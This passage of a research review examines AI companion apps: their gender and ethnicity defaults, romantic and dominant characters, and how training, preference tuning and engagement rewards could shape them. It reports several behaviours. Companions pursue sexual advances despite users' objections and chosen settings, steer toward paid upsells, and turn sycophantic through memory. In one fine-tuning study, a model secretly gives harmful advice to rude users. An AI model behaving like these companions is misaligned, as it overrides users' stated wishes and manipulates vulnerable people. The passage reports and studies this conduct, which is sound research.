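- Kieserman and colleagues found an ethnicity in only 16% of popular definitions. Japanese was the most common, at 21% of those, which is about 50 characters or 3% of the sample. Many other characters come from anime, but their definitions do not state an ethnicity.
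- Muldoon and Parke cite a survey of 222 virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. Only 1.4% appeared white. Influencers post to an audience and are not companions, so the figure cannot stand in for companion avatars.
- Rauh and colleagues found that Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. This shows how one company priced the options, not which ones it offered by default or which ones users chose.
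- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested how language models portray companions with a stated race, which is a question about behaviour and not about the range on offer.

Muldoon and Parke point out that Replika's app-store pictures prominently display many skin tones and hairstyles. In their view, this turns race into a selling point, with differences that are pleasant to look at and make no demands on the user. They also argue that Asian-looking companions can repeat an old image of Asian people as efficient and obedient. A count of companions by group would be useful, but it would not answer their main objection, because a platform could offer every group in equal numbers and still do both of these things.

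Character.AI lets authors upload a picture for their character or generate one. If many authors generate the picture from a short description, the image model's defaults could carry over into companion avatars, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Imposed on users, or chosen by them?

Critics see these characters as harmful scripts that companies sell to lonely people. Muldoon and Parke warn that someone who gets used to an always accommodating female partner may come to expect the same from real women. They present this as a risk, and their article includes no measurements of users before and after they started using a companion.

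The warning also applies poorly to male characters on Character.AI, who are often far from accommodating. Lee and Joseph worry instead that women might become emotionally dependent on a more powerful male character. They recommend studying this because their own data cover how creators set up characters, not what happens to users.

Others see the characters as interactive romance fiction. On this view, someone who chooses a possessive character for a story does not necessarily want a possessive partner. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman describes the characters as closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. Lee and Joseph also consider most of the site fairly harmless fan fiction, and find that its troubled relationships closely resemble those in existing romance novels. They note that critics have accused the genre of reinforcing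 gender roles, while some feminist scholars think it can also challenge them.

Alex Cardinell, the founder of Nomi, argues in The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that exploring desires with a chatbot can be safer than doing so in person, because a user can withdraw consent by closing the app. Cardinell has a commercial interest in this argument, but he identifies a real difference between a controlling character and a controlling partner.

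Some people find it harder than others to close the app. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,078 Reddit posts, including some from users who described themselves as addicted. One spent "basically the whole day" on Character.AI. Companion characters also differ from novels because their conversations have no fixed ending and they respond to the user personally. The comparison with fiction explains why people choose these characters, but it does not show that they affect people in the same way.

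Neither Character.AI study recorded users' gender. Supporters of the fiction view often assume that many users are women, which is plausible given how often greetings make the user the more feminine character, but users may not share their character's gender. The interviews about Soul involved women, and they show that users can choose a companion without welcoming everything it does.

The phrase "users choose" can also obscure the difference between people who write characters and everyone else. About 1 million people wrote the characters in Lee and Joseph's data, while the site had over 20 million monthly users. Most interactions involved a tiny fraction of the characters, so most people were choosing from characters that a small group had written and the site had made easy to find.

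Clearly labelled characters provide the strongest evidence that users choose this content. "Mafia Boss Fling" had over 130 million interactions, and its name gives users a good idea of what to expect. Evidence that apps impose the content is strongest when they show it before users state a preference, as Linky did when it displayed sexualised women to a tester.

Some complaints on Reddit fit neither description. Users described characters that turned romantic or sexual unprompted, even in role-play about a family. One user complimented a character once, and she immediately proposed. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, so this behavior may not be typical. But if neither the character's definition nor the user's messages called for romance, it must have come from the language model or the platform's hidden instructions.

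## What in a language model's training could favour romantic and dominant characters?

No published study appears to trace a companion character's romantic or domineering manner to the language model's training. When a character turns romantic unprompted, the cause could be the fiction in the model's training text, the preference tuning that follows, or a reward for keeping users in the chat. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly without measuring romance or dominance.

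### Can a chatbot pick up traits from characters in stories?

The closest experiment is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which tested ordinary assistants rather than companions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories about one person asking another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking turns rude, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In later chats about other topics, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

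Another test showed that a model can pick up an attitude that no character states. In the training stories, someone gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only the narration varied. After stories in which the helper's body language suggested dislike of the task, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

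The test most relevant to companions used two types of character with different quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. After training on both, the ordinary assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed.

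By analogy, a model asked to play "a boyfriend" with no stated temperament might draw on the boyfriends in its training text, including their jealousy. This is an inference from artificial stories about bees and crows. The researchers gave the model thousands of stories with the same quirk, whereas ordinary training text contains many kinds of boyfriend.

### Which types of men and women appear in fiction?

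If models learn temperament from fiction, it matters which temperaments fiction gives to men and women. In *Archetypes and gender in fiction*, Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) mapped 2,000 characters from 341 stories, mostly Western films and television series, using 72 million ratings from an online quiz. People placed the characters on 464 scales between opposites such as "emotional" and "logical". Many of the scales vary together, so the researchers could reduce them to six pairs of archetypes, which account for about three quarters of the variation.

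In the table, a positive score means that the typical character leans towards the second archetype in the pair.

| Pair of archetypes | Women's median | Men's median |
|---|---|---|
| Fool / Hero | 2.09 | 1.41 |
| Angel / Demon | towards Angel | slightly towards Demon |
| Traditionalist / Adventurer | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Lone Wolf / Diva | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Outcast / Sophisticate | −0.11 | −0.66 |
| Brute / Geek | 0.02 | −0.23 |

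The closest match to the possessive boyfriend is probably a mixture of two of these, Hero (powerful, capable and purposeful) and Demon (dangerous, corrupt and arrogant). Men in these stories lean slightly towards Demon, but women score higher on Hero, so the stories do not simply pair powerful men with weak women.

A better fit is the pattern that, among both male and female characters, those closer to Hero or Demon also got more masculine ratings. A model could learn to associate power and danger with masculinity, even though many of the heroes are women. However, the ratings describe a character's general personality, not how the character treats a lover. The raters were also self-selected internet users, and romance novels may follow a different pattern from films and television.

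### How much romance is in the training text?

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested what novels add to a language model by training two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, including romance and fantasy. On novels that neither had seen, the version trained partly on fiction correctly guessed 66% of the hidden words, compared with 54% for the version trained only on Wikipedia.

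Roland and So then read 50 passages, each by a different author, where training on fiction had helped the model most. Every passage had several characters interacting, and nearly all included at least one man and one woman. In one, from a romance novel, a woman can tell from a man's clenched jaw that he wants to argue. In another, from a sex scene, the narrator obeys a partner's order. The researchers conclude that when the model learns about gender from fiction, it mainly learns how men and women "exert force or power over each other".

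Comparing the two versions provides good evidence that a model learns about dialogue and relationships from novels. The conclusion about power is much weaker, because the researchers based it on reading 50 selected passages and did not count how often each gender had more power. BERT is also far smaller than current models and was not built for conversation.

The amount of romance varies between training collections. *The Pile* (2021), a large public collection, excludes fan fiction because other text was easier to obtain. It also excludes Literotica, a site for erotic stories, partly because the site would have been its only source of short fiction and might have biased models trained on the collection.

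At least one companion app, Chai, has used a model whose maker had trained it further on literature. Chai lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers chose this model, lit-6B, because ordinary conversation data had made their chatbot bland. PromptLayer's *lit-6B* page lists the extra text as 2 gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. Hugging Face's *Literature-3B-4096* page gives almost the same list for a similar model. Neither page gives the share of erotica, but its presence makes fiction a more plausible cause of unprompted romance on Chai than in a general-purpose model.

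According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), Lucy and Bamman found that GPT-3's stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power. GPT-3 predates the tuning that produced ChatGPT, so the association probably came from its training text.

The pattern is more mixed in later models. The same paper cites a study by Spillner in which women in ChatGPT's stories were overrepresented in some stereotypically male fields as well as in stereotypically female ones, perhaps because of efforts to reduce bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models favoured male characters when the prompt gave no personality trait, and favoured them less when it gave one. These studies cover stories in general, so they don't show how a model plays a romantic partner.

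### Do raters reward familiar characters?

Preference tuning could turn a mild tendency into a strong one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate chatbot replies favour familiar, predictable text, which it calls typicality bias. A reward model trained on such ratings would give conventional replies higher scores even when they were no better than unusual ones.

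To express this mathematically, the researchers measure how typical a reply is by its probability under the original model:

reward = true quality + α × log(original probability).

The number α is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the original model, as in the formula for image generators. Since exp(α × log p / β) equals p raised to the power α / β, the result is

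tuned probability ∝ original probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power matters. Suppose that a model chooses between two equally good replies, one from a domineering boyfriend and one from a gentle one, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At power 3, which requires α to be twice β, the split becomes

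0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77%

to 23%. At power 10, it is about 98% to 2%. If the gentle reply had started at 60%, the gentle boyfriend would have taken over instead. Typicality bias has no preference for dominance as such, so it can favour dominant characters only if the original model already found them typical.

The power applies to each separate reply, not to a whole archetype. This matters if one archetype is more formulaic than the other. Suppose that gentle boyfriends make up 60% of the original replies but in six different forms, with a probability of 10% each, while domineering ones make up 40% in only two forms, with 20% each. At power 3, the domineering share is

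(2 × 0.2³) / (2 × 0.2³ + 6 × 0.1³) = 73%.

The replies that were in the minority have become the majority because they are more alike. A stock figure such as the cold mafia boss could become more common in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how formulaic that figure's replies are.

### How strong is typicality bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured typicality with two large models that had not gone through preference tuning. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. Answers that were clearly more typical than their rivals were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than answers that were clearly less typical (one standard deviation either side of the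 average).

They also checked four other datasets with five smaller models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no bias. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness and, in one dataset, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

The bias therefore seems real, but the estimates of α do not show that it produces powers such as 3 or 10. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. The average is the whole reply's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, so the effect of α must be divided by the same number.

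For example, if α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, putting α straight into the formula gives a power of 1 + 0.57 / 0.1 = 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split into about 94/6. Allowing for replies of 100 tokens reduces the power to 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 100) = 1.057, which would change the split only to about 61/39. The length correction is not in the paper, and it assumes all replies are equally long. It suggests the measured bias alone would have little effect on long replies.

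Tuned models can nevertheless be very repetitive. When asked to name a US state, the models Zhang and colleagues tested kept giving the same few answers, such as California and Texas. But when asked to list several answers with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures that closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text. In creative writing, asking for answers this way made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. So tuned models seem to keep much of the variety they had before tuning but rarely produce it, and something other than the measured typicality bias may be largely responsible for the repetition.

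The type of tuning also matters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers does not always narrow a model's output. Some models started out more varied than the examples and others less varied, and training could move either kind closer to the examples. So if a platform trained a model on role-play transcripts, the mix of characters in those transcripts might matter more than any general tendency towards typical output.

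### What happens when a platform rewards engagement?

A reward for engagement could favour romantic or dominant characters even if neither was typical. Irvine and colleagues built such a reward for Chai.

1. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. The data recorded how many more messages the user sent and whether the user asked for a different reply.
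2. They trained reward models on this data to predict, for example, whether the user would continue the conversation.
3. For each new message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

They then compared groups of new users over 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of users still using the chatbot on day 30.

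| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| the user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are live experiments with users, so they show convincingly that selecting replies in this way increases use of the app. They don't show which kinds of reply the reward models favoured, because Irvine and colleagues reported conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, but did not measure flirtation, jealousy or dominance.

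Showing users the highest-scoring of several replies could make flirtation more common. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's possible replies are flirtatious and that the reward model always scores these highest. The chance that at least one of four replies is flirtatious is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, so users would see flirtation about three times as often. With 16 replies, which Irvine and colleagues also tried, the chance would be 97%. Jealous or demanding replies might also become more common, because they pressure the user to answer.

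But the reward could also work against romance. If flirtation made users leave, and the reward model always scored it lowest, users would see it only when all four replies were flirtatious, which is 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. Users can also ask for a different reply when they dislike an advance, and a reward model that predicts such requests would learn to score advances lower. Rewarding longer conversations might instead favour something harmless, such as ending each reply with a question.

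The data may also give heavy users more influence. Each chatbot reply is a separate entry in Chai's dataset, so a conversation with 100 replies counts 100 times. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and found that 34% included a request for fiction. About half of those involved fan fiction, and 27% were sexually explicit. But 2% of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of these conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced the share with fiction to 7.1%. If use of Chai was similarly concentrated, its reward models may have learned mostly from the tastes of a small group.

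Chai's method chose among replies without changing the language model. Irvine and colleagues planned to use new conversations to retrain the language model and the reward model in turn, which could create a feedback loop. In the example above, if the language model learned to flirt 59% of the time and the best of four replies was chosen again, users would see a flirtatious reply 97% of the time.

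Newer methods can train a character into a model more directly. *Open Character Training* (2025) used written descriptions of 11 personas to train three open models, first on pairs of better and worse replies and then on text each model generated about its own character. If a platform trained a flirtatious persona this way, the flirtation would be the company's deliberate choice rather than a side effect of training for engagement.

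### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could give the same character definitions to a base model that has only learned to continue text, a preference-tuned version of it, and that tuned version further trained with an engagement reward. Each definition should give a name, a job and a relationship to the user but no temperament, and should have a male and a female version. The user's messages would follow a fixed script. People who did not know which model had produced a conversation would then rate how romantic, possessive and controlling the character was.

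Each explanation predicts a different result if it is the main cause.

| Main cause | Base model | Preference-tuned model | With engagement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fiction in the training text | already strongly romantic or dominant | similar | similar |
| typicality bias | slightly romantic or dominant, with varied replies | much more so, with less varied replies | similar to the tuned model |
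| engagement | little romance or dominance | little | much more |

This comparison would show at which stage the behaviour appears, but not exactly why. A strong tendency in the base model could come from web forums or from novels. To test the effect of fiction, researchers could train two copies of the base model on equal amounts of extra fiction, one with romance and one without.

Researchers could test typicality bias by tuning one copy of a model with an ordinary reward model, and another with the same reward minus the part that depends on a reply's original probability. This resembles how Mannering and colleagues removed attractiveness from image scores. To test the effect of engagement, the control would be a chatbot that picks one of its four replies at random.

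The base model is the hardest to test fairly because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. *Story Imprinting* addressed this problem by first showing its base model a few sample dialogues. In a test of companions, the samples could themselves suggest a temperament, so researchers would have to give every model the same samples and repeat the test with several different sets.

Researchers could already run a smaller test with the data Chai has published. They could train a reward model on it, then write two versions of the next reply in the same chat, one flirtatious and one friendly, of equal length and both ending in a question. If the flirtatious version scored higher across many chats, that would be direct evidence that this kind of reward favours flirtation. The same method could compare possessive replies with relaxed ones.

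## Does a companion's behaviour depend on its assigned role and on the user?

In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) tested whether a romantic role changes how a language model behaves. They told five open models to adopt the identity of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. Some versions of this one-line instruction also gave the user a role, such as "I am your wife", and a baseline left the instruction out. No version described a temperament, so if the word "husband" alone made a model's answers angrier, the anger would be a default in the strict sense.

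The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, and two of Llama 3, released in 2024, so they are several generations old. All three experiments deal with abusive and controlling relationships. Grogan and colleagues present most of the scores only as charts, so the directions of the results are clearer than their exact sizes.

### Word associations and refusals

In the word-association experiment, the model received a pair of names such as Eric and Dianne, along with a list of words, and had to put one of the names next to each word. Some words suggest dominance ("command", "powerful") and others submission ("timid", "obedient"). The bias score is

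share of the woman's words that are submissive + share of the man's words that are dominant − 1.

The score runs from −1 (the woman gets all the dominant words) through 0 (no bias) to 1 (she gets all the submissive words). If Dianne gets five submissive words and one dominant word, and Eric gets the reverse, the score is 5/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.67. Other word lists contrasted violence with support, or unhealthy with healthy behaviour in a relationship.

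Larger models generally had higher bias scores, but the effect of a role depended on the list. In the largest Llama 3 model, female roles such as girlfriend produced the highest bias on the lists about unhealthy relationships. On the submissiveness lists, the model linked women with submission least when it had a female role and most when it had no role. The violence lists are hard to interpret because pairing "Dianne" with "hit" could mean that she hits someone or that someone hits her.

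Roles had a much clearer effect on refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts about abuse that produced no usable answer, usually because the model declined. The agreement test is described below.

| Model | Word associations: no role | Word associations: with a role | Agreement test: no role | Agreement test: with a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 92–99% | 16% | 70–77% |
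| Llama 2 13B | 28% | 94–98% | 11% | 87–95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19% | 72–78% | 1% | 25–27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 65–71% | 0% | 5–10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 2–10% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 2 13B answered most of these prompts, but almost none once it was assigned a romantic role. Its bias scores in that role come from those few answers, which may not be typical. Llama 3 70B is the only model that answered nearly every prompt, so its results deserve the most weight.

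### Anger, hurt and distress

The emotion experiment used 18 abusive situations and 11 controlling ones, each written as something the user had done to the companion. One begins "I became upset with you because dinner was not ready". The model named the emotion it associated with each event, either freely or from a list of nine. Anger is therefore a mistreated partner's reaction and does not show that a male companion would be aggressive towards the user.

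When Llama 3 70B chose emotions from the list, it picked anger for abusive situations more often in male roles than in female or neutral roles, where it picked distress more often. For controlling situations, it picked anger about as often in male roles as it did without a role.

The free answers complicate this result. The model answered "anger" most often in the husband role, but it also did so without a role. It leaned more towards "hurt" in the boyfriend role, and towards "hurt" and "fear" in the girlfriend role. So in this version the husband role didn't change the model's usual answer, while the other roles, including the other male one, moved it away from anger.

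Grogan and colleagues also calculated how much more often the model chose emotions stereotypical of a role's gender when assigned that role than when it had no role. They found no consistent increase, and female roles scored below zero in abusive situations. This is partly because their list counts distress as a neutral emotion, so a girlfriend who answers "distress" does not add to the female score. The user's role also mattered somewhat. In controlling situations, female roles gave the most stereotyped answers when the user was also a woman.

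### Agreeing with a controlling user

For the agreement test, the model had to decide whether each situation was abusive, or controlling, and the right answer was always yes. Sometimes the user hinted at the right answer and sometimes at the wrong one. The difference in accuracy between these two versions shows how easily the user can sway the model. The published formula simplifies to

score = (difference with the role / difference without it) − 1.

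Suppose a model without a role is right 90% of the time after a correct hint and 80% after a wrong one, a gap of 10 points. In the role of a boyfriend, the same model is right 90% and 65% of the time, a gap of 25 points. The score is 25/10 − 1 = 1.5. A gap that grew from 2 points to 5 would give the same score, so a companion can score high without giving in often.

Every type of role made Llama 3 easier to sway, especially about controlling behaviour. Users swayed male roles the most and female roles the least, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But men swayed male roles about controlling behaviour much less than women or users with no stated gender did. Roles made Llama 2 harder to sway than the baseline, but its two smaller versions had refused most of the questions about abuse.

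Grogan and colleagues suggest that an AI boyfriend or husband may act more submissively and be more prone to abuse. The test doesn't establish this, because choosing between "controlling" and "not controlling" is different from giving in during an argument. But a companion that agrees that controlling behaviour is fine could be harmful whether or not it plays a submissive character.

In all three experiments, the software always chose the model's most probable next word, and the researchers usually ran each prompt only about three times. The results therefore describe each model's most likely answer, not the range of replies a user would see.

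### Gender and submission in newer models

In the closest counterpart on newer models, a 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B two psychological questionnaires. Each prompt assigned the model an income level, race, gender and age, and the model rated how well statements such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to" described it. The table shows how many points higher or lower the models scored as white women than as otherwise identical white men.

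| Model | Aggression (scale 29 to 145) | Submissiveness (scale 16 to 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −12.2 | +4.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −3.3 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −7.4 | +2.6 |

All three models gave women the more submissive answers, but the differences were small on a 64-point scale. In GPT-5-nano, the gap between Black women and Black men was about 1 point. Income mattered far more. People with low incomes scored 9 to 18 points higher on submissiveness than people with high incomes. Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher than white men.

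These prompts gave the model no relationship with the user, so the audit does not repeat the romantic-role experiments. It also measures how a model describes a person, whereas the agreement test measures how it responds to pressure, so a model could describe a woman as submissive and still be harder to sway when playing a woman.

The effect of a character's personality can also depend on its gender. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), models wrote stories in the voice of an assigned persona. Dark personality traits made the stories more stereotyped, and the effect was larger for male personas. If the same holds in chat, describing a companion as "ruthless" could increase stereotyping more in a boyfriend character than in a girlfriend character.

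### Submissive companions and dominant characters

For the master's thesis *Me, My AI Boyfriend, and I*, Reilama (2024) studied companions in the apps themselves. She kept up relationships with two male companions, Xander on Replika and Elias on Nomi, for two to three months. She also asked a fixed set of questions to six companions on these two apps in three rounds, and to five companions on other apps in the first round. That makes 23 sessions, although the thesis gives the total as 17.

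When Reilama asked the six companions to describe themselves in five words, five used "empathetic" and the sixth used "compassionate". The male companions talked openly about their fears, put helping people ahead of gaining status, and mostly reacted well to the idea of being mistaken for a woman. Reilama concludes that companions of every gender take the submissive role and leave the dominant, traditionally masculine role to the user.

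Although passive in other ways, the companions did the pursuing. Replika's free version offered only friendship, yet Xander kept hinting at something more. Reilama argues that the apps sell this combination because it lets users feel desired without giving up control.

The thesis describes two apps in detail as they were in 2024, but one polite researcher had all the conversations. Reilama notes that companions tend to please and mirror the user, so her politeness may partly explain their gentle answers. The male companions also differed somewhat from the others. Xander used the words "confident", "outspoken" and "protective", which neither of the other Replika companions used. Reilama changed her own gender in the apps' settings between rounds, but one or two sessions per pairing are too few to show whether this affected the companions' behaviour.

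This picture seems to conflict with the popularity of dominant male characters on Character.AI, but the products work differently. Replika and Nomi users start with a companion that has little history, so the company's model and instructions largely determine how it behaves. On Character.AI, the character's author has often written him to be dominant. The users may also differ. Reilama cites web-traffic estimates that women make up 37% of visitors to Replika's site and 17% of visitors to Nomi's, but the large Character.AI studies did not record users' gender.

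"Power" also has two meanings here. A user who picks a mafia boss as a companion has less power than the character within the story, but can still decide whether the story continues. Reilama mostly describes this second kind of power, which is control over the companion, including its looks, personality and existence. A companion can obey the user in this sense by playing a domineering character.

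That control is not complete, however. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman described starting a relationship with a character from a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later told her "You look like an idiot" and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. Another woman's companion became so jealous of her real boyfriend that she started calling him "my boy best friend". *Fast-Food Intimacy* reports that women who used Soul's AI boyfriend also found him dismissive and controlling. Some users evidently get a domineering partner they did not want, though these accounts cannot establish how common this is.

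### Settings and requests to stop

Users have the most direct influence when they can edit the text that the model reads. Nomi, for example, lets them write a companion's backstory, desires and boundaries. The age test on Character.AI showed that models use such text. However, a boundary is harder to follow than an age because the model has to keep to it in every later reply.

Replika has a simpler control, a menu of relationships such as friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of the app, posted from 2017 to 2023, for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. They removed very short and long reviews and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 as relevant, and human readers confirmed 800.

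In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described advances that continued despite their objections. In 85, they reported that a specific control had failed. Some had told the chatbot to stop or repeatedly downvoted its messages. One had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Another wanted a friend but received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. Even some users who had paid for a romantic partner found the companion too sexual.

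The reviews cannot show how often these failures happened. The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but most users never write a review, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to write one. The researchers also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, so they don't know how many relevant ones it missed. A review also does not record how many conversations went well before one went wrong.

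Some of the advances may have come from the product's design rather than from what the language model had learned about how a friend or a brother behaves. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription, sometimes with a blurred photo. Xander's hints in the free version fit the same incentive to sell subscriptions, though Reilama could not see the company's instructions.

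The timing of the complaints also suggests that company decisions played a role. Complaints became more common around September 2022, when Replika's female avatars became able to send erotic selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews when male avatars could send them too. The paper dates this peak to December 2023, after its data end, but its timeline points to December 2022. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in response to an order from Italy's data protection authority. Press coverage in the same period may have prompted some reviews, but the company's restriction evidently worked better than users' downvotes.

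Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reported more success, saying that consistent interaction had gradually moved their companion away from the model's default personality. This is their own impression, and they could have become better at getting the replies they liked. The change was also fragile. After ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, participants felt that their companions had less autonomy, although the users had not asked for anything different.

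### What history and memory do in ordinary chatbots

A user's correction can last only if the system keeps a record of it. One Replika reviewer told the chatbot she had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but on the second day it "attempted to speak dirty" to her. Better memory could prevent such mistakes, but research on general chatbots suggests it can also make a model too agreeable.

In Jain, Park and colleagues' *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice about personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

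Each model answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that a model extracted from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
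| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the facts about the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, so a long history can change a model's behaviour even without information about the user.

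GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, did not change significantly, so memory does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. The students' gender and political views made no significant difference either, though with 38 students the test could detect only large effects.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested how personalisation affects users. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot with no memory, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a survey. The 992 participants in the final analysis talked to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

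Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation made almost no difference. Average closeness scores were 4.16 without it, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Participants noticed the personalisation, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Every group used a chatbot and answered the same questions each day, so some of the rise in closeness could come from getting used to the survey.

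The two studies are compatible because one measured what models wrote and the other mostly measured how people felt. Neither tested a companion, and the results might not apply to companions for several reasons.

Unlike a general assistant, a companion has a character to maintain. If its definition describes a jealous boyfriend, pleasing the user could mean dropping the jealousy or playing it more convincingly. Memory of earlier jealous scenes could also make similar ones more likely. Jain and colleagues left romantic conflicts out of their scenarios. They tested whether a model criticises the user, not whether it becomes possessive or submissive.

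Users also choose their companion's role and may behave differently because of it. *Frictionless Love* (2026) found more romance in users' interactions with a "soulmate" than with other types of companion. The conversation histories would then also differ, which makes it hard to separate the role's effect from the user's.

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues lasted only five days. In a pilot, the model had sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers told it not to do so in any of the three groups. This sensible precaution suppressed behaviour that could matter a great deal in a romantic companion. Companies that earn more when users stay longer may have less reason to give their companions such an instruction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that this incentive could make sycophancy a lasting trait of their products.

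## What should the default be, and can a model be retrained to it?

Whether a default is too high or too low depends on the target. Suppose a generator draws 100 nurses and 90 of them look like women. If the target is equal shares, the share of women is 40 percentage points too high. If the target is the US workforce, it is almost exactly right, because women made up 87.8% of registered nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. A model that drew women at that rate would often produce 90 in 100 pictures, since chance can easily move the count by about 6 either way.

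The six open models that drew 3,000 nurses, none of them men, fail both standards. People who disagree about what the default should be can therefore still agree that some defaults are wrong.

### Five possible targets

Equal shares require no statistics, and they don't carry past exclusion from a job into new pictures of it. They also suit a prompt such as "a person", which refers to no particular workforce. But each group's share depends on how people are divided into groups. Each ethnic group gets 25% of the pictures if the list has four groups, but about 17% if it has six. Equal shares can also be plainly wrong in context, as in Gemini's historical scenes.

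Matching real-world shares gives viewers an accurate idea of who does a job. However, someone has to choose the country and the year, and the figures may reflect discrimination as well as people's own choices. Some statistics make poor targets. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) decline to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because those records partly reflect how the police work.

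Matching the user's local population settles which country to use. A user in Seoul who asks for "a person" would usually get someone who looks Korean. However, the system has to know or guess where the user lives, and a minority that makes up 5% of the country would appear in only one picture in twenty. People who live elsewhere may also see the picture.

Another option is to guarantee variety within each batch, since users see only a handful of pictures. If a model draws nurses as women 90% of the time, which is close to the US figure, four separately generated pictures will all show women 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But requiring a man in every batch of four caps the share of women at 75%, well below the real share. It also does nothing for someone who asks for a single picture.

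Finally, the system could ask the user, who knows what the picture is for, instead of guessing. But many people would skip the question, so the system would still need a default for them. Users could also ask to leave a group out. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) points out that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

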